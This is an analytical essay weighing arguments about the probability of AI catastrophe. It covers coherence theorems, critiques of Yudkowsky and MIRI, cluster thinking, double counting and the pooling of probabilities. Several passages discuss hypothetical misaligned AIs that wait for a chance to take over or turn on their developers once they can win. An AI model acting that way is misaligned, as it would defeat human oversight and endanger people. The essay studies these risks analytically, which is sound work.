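A sound argument that doesn't mention code, training or speed would hold for any architecture. Coherence arguments are the clearest example. Yudkowsky made one central to a 2016 introduction to AI risk, and Garfinkel's essay lists them among the arguments he had overrated.

They draw on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, which is called completeness, and its preferences must not go round in a circle, which is called transitivity. There are two further conditions, about how it values mixtures of gambles. If an agent meets all four, there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when

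E[*u*(A)] > E[*u*(B)]

where E is the average over a gamble's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent behaves as though it were maximising expected utility.

An agent that breaks these conditions can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, ending up with what she started with and three pennies poorer. According to the coherence argument, a very capable AI would not keep making such mistakes, so it would come to maximise expected utility, and would then pursue some goal relentlessly and find power useful.

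Shah objected that the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function is about. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the universe in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Nobody would call this robot goal-directed or be afraid of it. A utility function like this exists for any behaviour, so we can't predict anything about what an AI will do just from knowing that it will maximise expected utility. Ngo concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly right, although he thought the issue more complex than Shah had made it.

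An earlier step in the argument also has a gap. Someone may be unable to rank two careers, even when one comes with a small bonus. She isn't indifferent between them, because then she would prefer the one with the bonus. Her preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them, but she can avoid losing anything by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down.

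In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defended the weaker claim that AIs face pressure to become goal-directed. For example, an AI that is losing out by its own standards has a reason to change. This claim is plausible, but it doesn't support near-certainty, because other pressures can outweigh this one. It also still requires a definition of "goal-directed" that excludes the twitching robot.

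Shah's later clarification of his objection weakens Garfinkel's example. He had been attacking the idea that coherence arguments imply danger without further assumptions about the world or the AI's utility function. Both he and Habryka doubted that Yudkowsky had relied on the theorem alone. Habryka thinks the central argument is about competition and economic efficiency, which favour AIs that don't waste resources. This argument rules out the robot that only twitches, since nobody would pay for it. But most of the support then comes from claims about developers and markets, which are much less certain than a theorem.

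Garfinkel said he hadn't considered this more favourable reading and might remove the example. MIRI's current case for goal-directed AI doesn't need the theorem, because it relies mainly on what long and difficult tasks require. But if the theorem had been enough, there would have been no need to ask whether deep learning made a difference.

### Garfinkel's corrections and Ngo's objection

Garfinkel made other corrections after the discussion. He explained how he had chosen his examples, which he had previously only called cherry-picked. While reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, he had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident prediction guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and he used the examples that came to mind. Two were predictions Yudkowsky made around 2000, when he was about 20. One was that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction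 by default, and the other was that his own small team would create an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky has since disavowed his work from before 2003.

Garfinkel also restated his point about takeoff, which was that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident that it would be fast. He noted that when other people later published arguments for a slow takeoff, a number of readers found them persuasive, which suggests that the earlier writers hadn't dealt with those arguments. He was not claiming that fast takeoff had turned out to be wrong, and his criticism would be fair even if one happened tomorrow. He still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

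Ngo disliked the whole approach. He argued that people who make few bold claims have few visible mistakes, and that for someone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought we should look to pioneers mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously, and much less for exact probabilities.

Garfinkel replied that even if Yudkowsky was unusually original, his probabilities didn't necessarily deserve extra weight. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some people are early because they believe things before there is enough evidence.

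The two men disagree less about the probability itself than this exchange suggests. Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, and he gave Yudkowsky's overall worldview a 15 or 20% chance of being right. He argued that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, a funder's decision would rarely change. He may be right, but the difference between 90% and 45% matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how likely catastrophe is.

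### The same conclusion from different premises

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible* (2025). She says she seriously worries about superintelligent AI, but she found it suspicious that almost everything about how people build AI had changed since 2008 while the core of MIRI's story had stayed the same.

Collier's best example is the claim that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, which the book gives as a reason to expect AIs to have strange goals. Yet Yudkowsky already expected strange goals in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs. His reason was that an AI's values would change drastically while it rapidly improved itself. If that is correct, it hardly matters how anyone built the weaker AI that came before. Collier concluded that the book's thesis was "selectively permeable to evidence", since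 the book used facts about current AI when these helped and fell back on pure reasoning when they didn't.

Reaching the same conclusion by two routes isn't a fault in itself, but the routes can't always be combined. If learning that AIs are grown should raise our confidence in catastrophe, then learning that they were crafted should have lowered it. Someone can't consistently claim that the opacity of neural networks is strong evidence for catastrophe and also that they would have been just as confident without it.

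MIRI can answer, without contradicting itself, that it always thought crafted AI was somewhat less dangerous and worked on crafted AI for that reason. But in that case, some of its present confidence depends on how well it understands deep learning.

The review *i enjoyed most of iabied* makes the related complaint that the book sometimes claims everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and sometimes drops the qualification about techniques. The reviewer is sympathetic to the qualified claim but thinks both ways of getting from it to the unqualified one involve dubious steps. The difference would matter a lot if developers changed their methods again.

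Collier also noticed that fast takeoff, once a key part of MIRI's argument, gets two sentences in the book's introduction and no defence. She thinks the book's argument still needs it. The book claims that humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, and she sees no reason to believe this if AI improves continuously and people can learn from each version. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

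He can partly support this, since an AI waiting for a real chance to take over could get one after slow progress as well as fast. But slow progress would give people more time and more failures to study, which should make catastrophe at least somewhat less likely if they learned anything useful. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe at any speed has to argue that they would learn nothing useful.

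### Whether the theory could fail a test

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) went further and compared the book's methods to theology. Barnett, who had asked whether the argument was older than deep learning, founded Mechanize with his two co-authors. The company makes environments in which AI companies train their models, and its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. The founders would lose business if governments stopped AI development, as MIRI wants. This financial interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

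Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AIs but none about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make AIs with such abilities friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along. Barnett and colleagues don't try to settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or whether those claims had always been too vague to be proved wrong.

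Strictly speaking, the theory can fail. If somebody builds a superintelligence with current methods and humanity survives, Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. The trouble is that nobody can safely run this test, and the opposing view has the same problem. Call the theory that AIs will turn on people once they can win *T*, and the theory that they will stay friendly *F*. After some observation *E*, such as an AI behaving well today, their relative probability is

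P(*T* | *E*) / P(*F* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E* | *F*)] × [P(*T*) / P(*F*)]

If both theories made the observation equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds between them stay the same. When two theories agree about all the evidence so far, that evidence doesn't favor either one, so optimists can't call *T* untested while treating *F* as confirmed.

But this defence works only if *T* made friendly behaviour as likely as *F* did. Suppose that under *T*, as people understood it ten years ago, there was a 50% chance that AIs as capable as those of 2025 would be as cooperative as they were, while under *F* the chance was 90%. The cooperation then favours *F* by 1.8 to 1, and someone who began at even odds should now give *T* about 36%. The complaint that MIRI explains data only afterwards is therefore partly right, because a theory that allows for many outcomes can't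 gain much when one of them happens, and it loses ground to a theory that firmly predicted that outcome.

However, someone who began 99% confident in *T* would still be about 98% confident. Evidence of this strength barely moves someone that confident, so the important question, which Garfinkel raised, is whether anyone had good grounds for such confidence to begin with. Yudkowsky told Ngo that advance prediction is the wrong test for ideas this general, but that doesn't supply those grounds, because a theory excused from such tests can't gain support by passing them.

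Barnett and colleagues also compare AI to a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. Countless motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence. They are right that counting possible motives is a poor way to estimate probabilities. But people can dismiss the poisoning because they know from experience that coworkers rarely poison each other. Nobody has such experience with AIs that could defeat humanity, so the example doesn't show that those AIs would be safe.

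Like Collier, the founders reject the sharp line between the time before an AI can win and the time after. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, when people can see and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered this kind of objection with a story about enslaved dragons, who will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the owners learn nothing useful while the dragons are small.

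### Lowering, widening and restating

Critics often fail to distinguish three demands: that believers lower their probability of catastrophe, that they hold that estimate less confidently, and that they restate their argument so that it applies to deep learning.

A lower probability is the hardest of these to justify. It requires either evidence that catastrophe won't happen or a lower estimate to return to once the argument is set aside, and a gap in the argument provides neither. Philosophers call such a gap undercutting evidence, because it removes the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. That figure doesn't follow from his objections to Yudkowsky, and someone who put the chance at 30% could accept all of them.

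Becoming less certain can mean admitting that an estimate isn't robust, as Garfinkel did when he said his own low figure came with a lot of volatility. It can also mean moving away from an extreme, but then it applies to optimists too. A person who stops trusting every detailed model of advanced AI has a reason to move away from 1% as well as from 99%.

A request to restate the argument doesn't favour any particular level of confidence. Collier was disappointed that the book didn't explain why MIRI's view was still relevant now that people know so much more about AI. Barnett and colleagues raise an objection that such an explanation would have to address. They reject the book's comparison of training with natural selection, because natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly,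 so they think it is more like learning in a brain. That kind of learning can shape values, so a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too.

If they are right, developers mostly get what they train for, and MIRI's third premise is doubtful. The example isn't wholly reassuring, since people sometimes abandon their childhood morals when they become rich or powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares might be able to show that trained networks would do the same, which would let them keep or even raise their estimate. But they would need evidence about how training shapes goals, which nobody had when they first became confident.

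## The view that many partial arguments should be weighed together

Someone can accept every criticism of the early arguments and still be seriously worried about AI for other reasons. A cluster thinker would say that no single argument about advanced AI is reliable enough to make anyone nearly certain of catastrophe, but that several imperfect arguments for the same conclusion can justify serious concern. If one of those arguments turns out to depend on an outdated model of AI systems, the cluster thinker loses only part of the support for their view.

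### Why one argument is not enough

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and former GiveWell employee, changed how he reasoned partly because he had trouble assessing AI risk. He had wanted one relatively strong argument for or against making AI risk a priority, which required him to decide what kind of AI people would build by default. His views kept changing, often by a lot, as he learned more. Meanwhile, new evidence seemed to confirm some other people's views more often than his. He eventually worked out that these people relied on many weak, largely independent arguments rather than one strong one.

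Sinick's test case was whether studying a quantitative subject raises a student's later earnings. He listed six weak arguments that it does, such as the high pay of engineering graduates, and found a reasonable counterargument to each. If each counterargument independently has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that all six succeed is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. Sinick knew that some of the counterarguments overlapped, so he settled on being about 90% confident that studying a quantitative subject raises earnings.

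The same arguments, taken together, wouldn't justify 90% confidence in an AI catastrophe. An argument about AI can hold up against every objection and still show only that catastrophe is possible, or more likely than most people think. Several such arguments might reasonably bring someone to 10% or 30%, but they would have to be unusually good to bring anyone to 99%.

Cluster thinkers also have reasons to distrust a single long chain of argument. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how AI should cope with lasting moral disagreement, but one passage discusses why long abstract arguments are fragile. Small differences in premises or definitions can lead to very different conclusions. Long, abstract arguments are also hard to check, which leaves room for hidden errors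 and for reasoning towards a conclusion the author already wants. Even if every step looks sound, an argument can become less reliable as it moves away from anything people have observed. Leibo and colleagues therefore think it is prudent for outsiders to be more reluctant to accept an argument as its chain gets longer.

Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They acknowledge that the arguments for existential risk have weight. They don't measure how often long arguments fail. They warn against relying on such arguments for assurances of safety, so their warning applies at least as much to a long abstract argument that AI will be harmless.

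In *Beware brittle arguments*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) made a related point about whether trends such as economic growth are good overall. Growth might increase accidents or meat consumption, but he thought that arguments focused on one such drawback usually depend on several uncertain propositions, and so are too weak to outweigh the generally good effects. Someone could use the same reasoning against a specific story of AI catastrophe, since new technology has mostly been good for people. But the reasoning works only if AI belongs with the trends that usually turn out well, which people worried about AI deny.

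### Combining arguments of different kinds

Cluster thinkers need some way to combine detailed arguments with cruder evidence. An inside view judges a case from its own causal details, while an outside view judges it from the record of similar cases or from expert opinion. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) recommended combining several outside views, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusting the result with an inside view. Luke Muehlhauser was running MIRI at the time, so the method has had supporters on both sides of the argument about AI risk.

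In his example, a visitor to San Francisco picks a Thai restaurant she expects to enjoy by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own liking for Asian food. If she then eats a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, she should stop trusting that prediction until the effect wears off, because she knows something specific about her case that the reviews and her friend's opinion don't reflect.

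MIRI can claim to know something equally specific about AI, namely that training rewards behaviour without fixing goals. But a claim about what a superintelligence would want is harder to check than the visitor's theory, which she can test by biting a lemon, so a cluster thinker would make a smaller adjustment.

Muehlhauser's example of a successful inside view also turned out to be less clear than it looked. Processor speeds had risen for decades, but engineers who understood power consumption and heat could expect them to stop rising around 2005, which they did. When a commenter asked whether anyone had predicted this, a researcher looked into it for Muehlhauser and found industry reports warning that it might happen, but no one who had said it would. A software developer in the same discussion, however, remembered the change as obvious.

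Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who had helped Karnofsky with the mathematics of cluster thinking, later applied a similar method to AI. He uses "anchor" to mean anything broadly similar to future AI that people can use to predict it. According to *More Is Different for AI*, the overview of his series of posts, most discussions of how AI might fail use existing systems or humans as anchors. Existing systems are an imperfect guide because neural networks have changed qualitatively as developers made them larger. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) therefore added thought experiments. He considered three anchors much better than two, though each has weaknesses.

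In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt extended the list and gave each anchor a rough weight. Current machine learning gets 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Evolution, the economy, humans, corporations, biological systems and non-human animals get 0.5 or less each. Thought experiments have about 19% of the total weight and current machine learning 37%. He says the right weights depend on the question, and these weights are not an estimate of danger.

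Someone who used these weights would lose fairly little if the old thought experiments proved misleading. They would lose more if developers abandoned deep learning, because much of what people have learned from current systems might no longer apply.

### Five perspectives on AI risk

A cluster thinker estimating the probability of catastrophe can weigh at least five perspectives: theoretical argument, expert opinion, the record of earlier technologies, the observed behaviour of AI models, and competitive incentives. These perspectives depend on AI architecture in different ways.

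Some theoretical arguments depend much more than others on how developers build advanced AI. MIRI states most of its premises for any sufficiently powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, argues more specifically in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* that dangerous goals could be difficult to avoid, especially if developers use deep learning. If developers switched to another method, somebody would have to work out how much of Cotra's argument still applied.

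Karnofsky values expert opinion because it often predicts which side the arguments he hasn't thought of yet will support. Although people can consult experts whatever kind of AI exists, experts usually have some kind of AI in mind when they form an opinion. If an expert became worried by imagining a self-rewriting program and hasn't reconsidered since, her opinion depends on architecture as much as the argument that persuaded her does.

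Using the record of earlier technologies to forecast AI's effects doesn't require claims about code or neural networks, but someone has to decide which cases AI resembles. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects comparisons that people have used, including the effects of human intelligence, corporations and the most advanced current AI, and notes that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Comparing AI with electricity gives a low probability of catastrophe, while comparing it with the arrival of humans among the other animals gives a high one. Muehlhauser calls this kind of disagreement "reference class tennis". He suggests using several comparisons and saying "an outside view" rather than "the outside view".

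Yudkowsky had complained about this quarrel too, and about people who rely on one favourite comparison and draw conclusions more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. For really new things, he recommended picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided. He could say that catastrophe is such a conclusion, but a cluster thinker would answer that the support isn't lopsided enough for near-certainty.

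Observed behaviour depends on architecture more than any other perspective on the list does. Tests of language models show how trained networks behave, but they would reveal much less about a hand-written program. Nobody could have used this perspective in 2008, because the models didn't exist. Deep learning therefore made the old system model less relevant and gave cluster thinkers a new source of evidence, which could raise or lower their estimates.

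Leibo and colleagues describe a free-rider problem, in which everyone benefits from a safer world but each company or country would prefer the others to pay for it, so there may be too little safety. These competitive incentives depend little on an AI's architecture, except that architecture affects how much an AI costs to build. In the basement scenario nobody could count the competitors, whereas frontier deep learning requires data centres and large organisations, which governments can find.

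Incentives alone also can't support a high estimate. Companies that skimp on safety will cause a catastrophe only if AI is very dangerous without precautions, and people have to learn that from theory or observed behaviour. So although incentives appear on the list as a separate perspective, they are closer to an extra premise in the theoretical argument.

### Double counting

Sinick thought that hidden connections between arguments were the main reason careful people go wrong with this method. He imagined an investor with four reasons to back a start-up: the industry is growing, her colleagues like the project, it looks good to her, and impressive people are joining the industry. A speculative bubble could explain all four, in which case she has hardly any reason to invest.

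An example from Karnofsky has the same problem on a small scale. He listed four reasons to expect a baseball team to win, including that it wins more than half its games and that its starting pitcher has a winning record. But a pitcher's record depends partly on how well his teammates bat, so these two reasons overlap.

The danger is greater with expert opinion about AI, because many experts have read the same few books and essays. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks an expert is twice as likely to be worried if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Five worried experts who reached their views separately would multiply the odds by 2^5, or 32, and raise the estimate to 78%. If the same book persuaded all five, and none of them would have noticed a mistake in it, they count as one expert and the estimate rises only to 18%.

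The right figure is usually between these. An expert who studies an argument and finds no mistake adds some evidence, and how much depends on how likely she was to find a mistake if there was one. But people who find the arguments for AI risk persuasive are more likely to work on reducing it, and people who find them unpersuasive may be more willing to build AI, so agreement within either group is weaker evidence than it looks.

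Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on Karnofsky's essay, described a version of the problem that arises even when one person works alone. If someone with two models, A and B, notices a slight variation on A and counts it as a third model, the combined answer can change considerably, although they have learned almost nothing. He suggested dividing A's weight between the two versions or, better, keeping track of how independent the models are. Karnofsky agreed and said that assuming independence exaggerates how much robustness each additional model provides.

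This affects what someone should conclude when a system model fails. If the model of AI as a self-rewriting program made certain thought experiments persuasive, and those thought experiments then persuaded the experts, the model's failure weakens the support from both theory and expert opinion. The rest of the case keeps its support only to the extent that it had other sources.

### Single chains in public debate

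Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how people argue about AI in public. They used language models to extract guests' reasoning from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third checked the summaries against the transcript and wrote a final version. The three models then used the same process to identify each guest's conclusions, the premises behind them and the links between the premises. The models also added premises that guests seemed to rely on but didn't state, and found such premises behind 76% of the conclusions.

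In this study, a chain is a set of linked premises that leads to a conclusion. Chains typically had four to seven premises. The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and only 118 (6.1%) rested on more than one chain. At first sight, nearly all the guests seem to have been sequence thinkers.

But the figure probably understates how often they combined arguments. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave three separate arguments that people overstate the catastrophic risks. One was that AI assistants would block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. The models recorded all three arguments as a single chain. They also found more than five conclusions per guest appearance on average, so a guest with five reasons for worry might be recorded as having five conclusions, each supported by one chain.

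The count also depends on how the models divide up what a guest says. From the same thirty summaries, Koçak and colleagues obtained 109 chains in November 2025 and 200 in June 2026. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of the 200 without reservation, which is good evidence that the chains are faithful to the summaries, but other ways of dividing the summaries might be equally faithful. One host also invited and questioned all the guests, and Koçak and colleagues note that the reasoning people give in public may not be what led them to their opinions.

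Together, the guests made a much wider range of arguments than any of them did alone. The models sorted the causal arguments about existential risk into 70 mechanisms across the two sides. Twelve guests relied on the same pessimistic mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, and treating these as twelve separate reasons for worry would be double counting. But a listener who collected different mechanisms, and checked that they really were different, could use cluster thinking even if every guest had given her only one chain of reasoning.

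### Rationalisation

Karnofsky noticed that intelligent cluster thinkers sometimes give a single, unconvincing reason for what they believe. He suspected that they were weighing many perspectives, couldn't list them all with their weights, and so mentioned one that seemed fairly important. A podcast guest might also mention only one of many reasons for a belief.

Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, replied that this looks very similar to rationalisation, in which a person whose argument is refuted produces another, regardless of how much either argument had to do with their original conclusion. She asked how Karnofsky could tell the difference, in himself or in others. He answered that it is often not easy, that he makes mistakes in both directions, and that he gives the person's view an intermediate amount of weight until he knows more. That is a sensible way to treat other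 people's views, but it doesn't help anyone detect rationalisation in themselves.

Beckstead worried at least as much about his own reasoning as about other people's. If he has ten arguments for a view, a critic will rarely bother to refute several of them at once, so he can always say that he has nine left. He proposed that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the other arguments whenever one is seriously weakened. Karnofsky agreed that people could use cluster thinking to rationalise their views. He thought they could do the same with sequence thinking, but that its transparency helps those who seek out criticism.

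Beckstead's rule applies to the failure of the basement scenario. Someone who had counted it among ten reasons for worry should have lowered their estimate by whatever it contributed, then checked whether the other nine relied on the same assumptions. If their estimate didn't move, it may never have depended on that reason. The rule also applies to someone who dismissed the danger because they thought capable AI was a century away, then found a new reason to dismiss it when capable AI arrived. Writing down the weights in advance, as Steinhardt did, makes such substitutions easier to notice.

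### One argument against many

A person who weighs many perspectives may also let several unimportant ones outweigh the one that matters. Besides the nuclear meltdown example, Beckstead imagined a donor who scores charities on several criteria. An opera charity with excellent staff, transparent finances and plenty of room for more funding might score higher than a vaccination charity that is only average on these criteria, although vaccines do far more good. Karnofsky thought his reply about the meltdown largely dealt with this case too, though he could imagine preferring a particular opera charity to a particular vaccination charity.

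For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to let several comforting but barely relevant comparisons outweigh a sound argument that AI differs from everything in the comparison. Cotton-Barratt's comments suggest a way to avoid this. He pointed out that when two models confidently give radically different answers, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth probably isn't halfway between them. The disagreement is a reason to find out which model is wrong. If theory implies a 99% chance of catastrophe and the record of past technologies implies 2%, a compromise figure may be the best available for now, but it shouldn't end the inquiry.

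Karnofsky agreed that re-examining models in this way can be very useful. He also noted that people who combine models often discard outliers, which has much the same effect as limiting their weight. He thought that if one component of a quantitative prediction system disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion, it would more likely contain a coding error than a great insight. Few people think MIRI's argument contains such a simple error, though, and critics who want to reject it rather than give it little weight still have to show where it goes wrong.

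Robert Wiblin, one of Garfinkel's interviewers in 2020, described a case in which limiting the weight of an argument seems absurd. Someone who believes nothing exists beyond the solar system compares a charity that promotes space colonisation with one that doesn't. The space charity gets five out of five for its possible impact but loses overall. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than anyone thought. The space charity already has the maximum score, so the decision stays the same.

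Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking improves the typical outcome and the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. But he thought its failures, though fewer, would be concentrated where the stakes are highest, because in those cases one insight matters much more than everything else. Karnofsky disagreed that the method sacrifices the average outcome for the typical one. He thought an ideal reasoner could rationally react to the discovery in the same way, and that sequence thinking can lead to clearly irrational choices, not just ones that are wrong most of the time.

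Whether AI causes a catastrophe is a yes-or-no question, so Wiblin's conjecture partly supports using cluster thinking to answer it, but his worry about concentrated failures still applies. A forecaster might give each of a hundred alleged technological dangers a 1% chance because such warnings have a poor record. If exactly one of the dangers turns out to be real, her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish it from the other ninety-nine. To do better, she would have to move well away from 1% based on the details of a particular danger, and those details usually come from the kind of explicit argument whose weight she limits.

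Karnofsky's solution was to use sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to judge them. He hoped some people would keep working on seemingly important ideas and strengthen the case for them. When a cluster thinker says she sees no flaw in an argument but isn't giving it much weight, he recommends asking how uncertain the argument is and whether very different arguments lead to the same conclusion. So someone who wants to persuade her that AI is dangerous would do better to find evidence that doesn't rely on the usual assumptions about goals than to restate those assumptions more carefully.

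## How much an estimate should move when its system model is lost

When a system model fails, sequence thinkers and cluster thinkers can both easily calculate how far their estimates should fall. But the calculation requires numbers that most people never wrote down while they still believed the model, and they disagree about what those numbers should have been.

### The branch nobody filled in

Imagine a sequence thinker in 2008, with numbers invented for illustration. Let *M* be the old system model, in which a hand-written program rewrites its own code, and let *D* be catastrophe. She thinks M is 80% likely to be right. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if M is right and 30% if it is wrong, so her overall estimate is

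P(D) = P(M) × P(D | M) + P(not M) × P(D | not M) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

When she learns that M is wrong, only the second branch is left, and her estimate falls from 78% to 30%. If she had put the risk at 90% in both branches, her estimate would have stayed at 90%.

Two people can therefore agree that M failed, how likely it was and how dangerous it would have been, and still end up 60 points apart solely because they disagree about P(D | not M). When MIRI says its core premises hold for any powerful optimiser, it is in effect claiming that this probability was always high.

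Someone's numbers are consistent only if her estimate before the news was the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely she thought each outcome was. Suppose she put the risk at 78% in 2008, gave M an 80% chance, and now says 90% because M has been ruled out. Then she must have put the risk under M at 75%, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78. If she never thought the hand-written program less dangerous than neural networks, something other than the switch must have raised her estimate.

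"Not M" also covers very different possibilities. In 2008 it included neural networks, copies of human brains and methods nobody had thought of. Suppose our sequence thinker assigned neural networks half of that branch's probability, with a 50% risk, and put the risk for the other half at 10%. Her average for the branch is 30%, but she now knows that developers use neural networks, so her estimate should be 50%.

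Any value given to P(D | not M) in 2008, before anyone knew what would replace M, was a guess that better information could easily have changed. The risk depends partly on what goals training produces, which nobody could study in large networks at the time. The premises that don't mention architecture did give some support for a high value. Yudkowsky also said in 2008 that people who don't understand their own AI have no grounds for expecting it to behave well, so he has a better claim than most to have judged this probability early, though he didn't give a number.

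Even a guess from 2008 has one advantage over a number chosen today, because nobody could have picked it to keep their total estimate unchanged. Optimists face a similar temptation, since they can choose a number for the branch after years of using polite chatbots. Both sides could avoid the problem next time by writing down now what they would believe if developers abandoned deep learning.

### The same loss among four perspectives

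A cluster thinker has several perspectives to weigh. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the abstract argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, expert opinion 10%, the record of earlier technologies 2% and the behaviour of existing AI models 20%. She gives the abstract argument a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. Her estimate is

0.4 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 42%

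Then the system model behind the abstract argument fails. If the model was only an illustration, the argument keeps its weight and she stays at 42%. If she now trusts the argument half as much, its weight drops to 0.2, the same as each of the other three. The weights must add up to 1, so she rescales them to a quarter each, and her estimate is 31%. If the argument is worthless without the model, she drops it, gives the other three a third each, and ends up at 11%.

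Her estimate still changed a lot under cluster thinking, because 36 of its original 42 points came from one argument. If she had given that argument a weight of only 0.1 and split the rest equally, she would have started at 19%, so dropping the argument would have moved her estimate less, but she would still have finished at 11%.

These figures assume that the other perspectives don't change. If the experts were worried because of the same argument, their 10% estimate should fall too.

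### Averaging probabilities or odds

Philosophers call a plain average of probabilities "linear pooling". Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, describe it as splitting the difference, so that someone who thinks a claim is 40% likely moves to 60% after reading a columnist who says 80%.

The main alternative is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A person converts each probability to log-odds, takes the weighted average and converts the result back:

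log[P/(1 − P)] = *w₁* log[*p₁*/(1 − *p₁*)] + *w₂* log[*p₂*/(1 − *p₂*)] + …

This is the same as taking a geometric mean of the odds. With equal weights, the cluster thinker multiplies her four odds, 9 × 1/9 × 1/49 × 1/4 = 1/196, and takes the fourth root to get about 1/3.74. That is a probability of 21%, compared with 31% from the plain average.

| Weight of the abstract argument | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
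|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42% | 35% |
| Halved | 31% | 21% |
| Dropped | 11% | 8% |

For Pettigrew and Weisberg's reader, averaging log-odds would give 62% instead of 60%, which hardly matters. The choice can matter much more when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If the abstract argument implied 99.99% instead of 90%, the plain average would rise from 42% to 46%, but the log-odds average would rise from 35% to 90%. With log-odds averaging, a perspective that implied exactly 100% would override all the others. So plain averaging does roughly what sandboxing is supposed to do, which is to keep one very confident argument from dominating.

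Which method is right depends on how the perspectives are related. In the comments on GiveWell's essay, Cotton-Barratt distinguished between assuming that exactly one model is correct and assuming that each provides independent information. If exactly one is correct, and each model's weight is the probability that it is the correct one, the plain average follows from the laws of probability. This extends the calculation with M and not M to more than two possibilities. Cotton-Barratt thought neither assumption could be strictly true. Karnofsky said that his models were overlapping ways of looking at a problem rather than rival hypotheses. For models like that, the laws of probability don't require the plain average.

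Steinhardt pointed to an argument for geometric averaging, that the order of steps doesn't matter. Suppose new evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe. If the cluster thinker averages log-odds, she gets the same answer whether she combines her perspectives first or updates each of them first. If she averages probabilities, she gets 60% if she combines first and 49% if she updates first. Cotton-Barratt replied that people who treat the models as competing hypotheses can avoid this discrepancy by also updating the weights, giving more weight to models that made the evidence more likely. In this example, both orders then give 60%.

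The choice also affects published estimates of AI risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow estimated the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The plain average is 3.7%, while averaging log-odds gives 1%, which is also the middle possibility. The lower figure better describes a typical case, but someone who wants to know how likely catastrophe is should use 3.7%, because there is a one in three chance that the risk is 10%.

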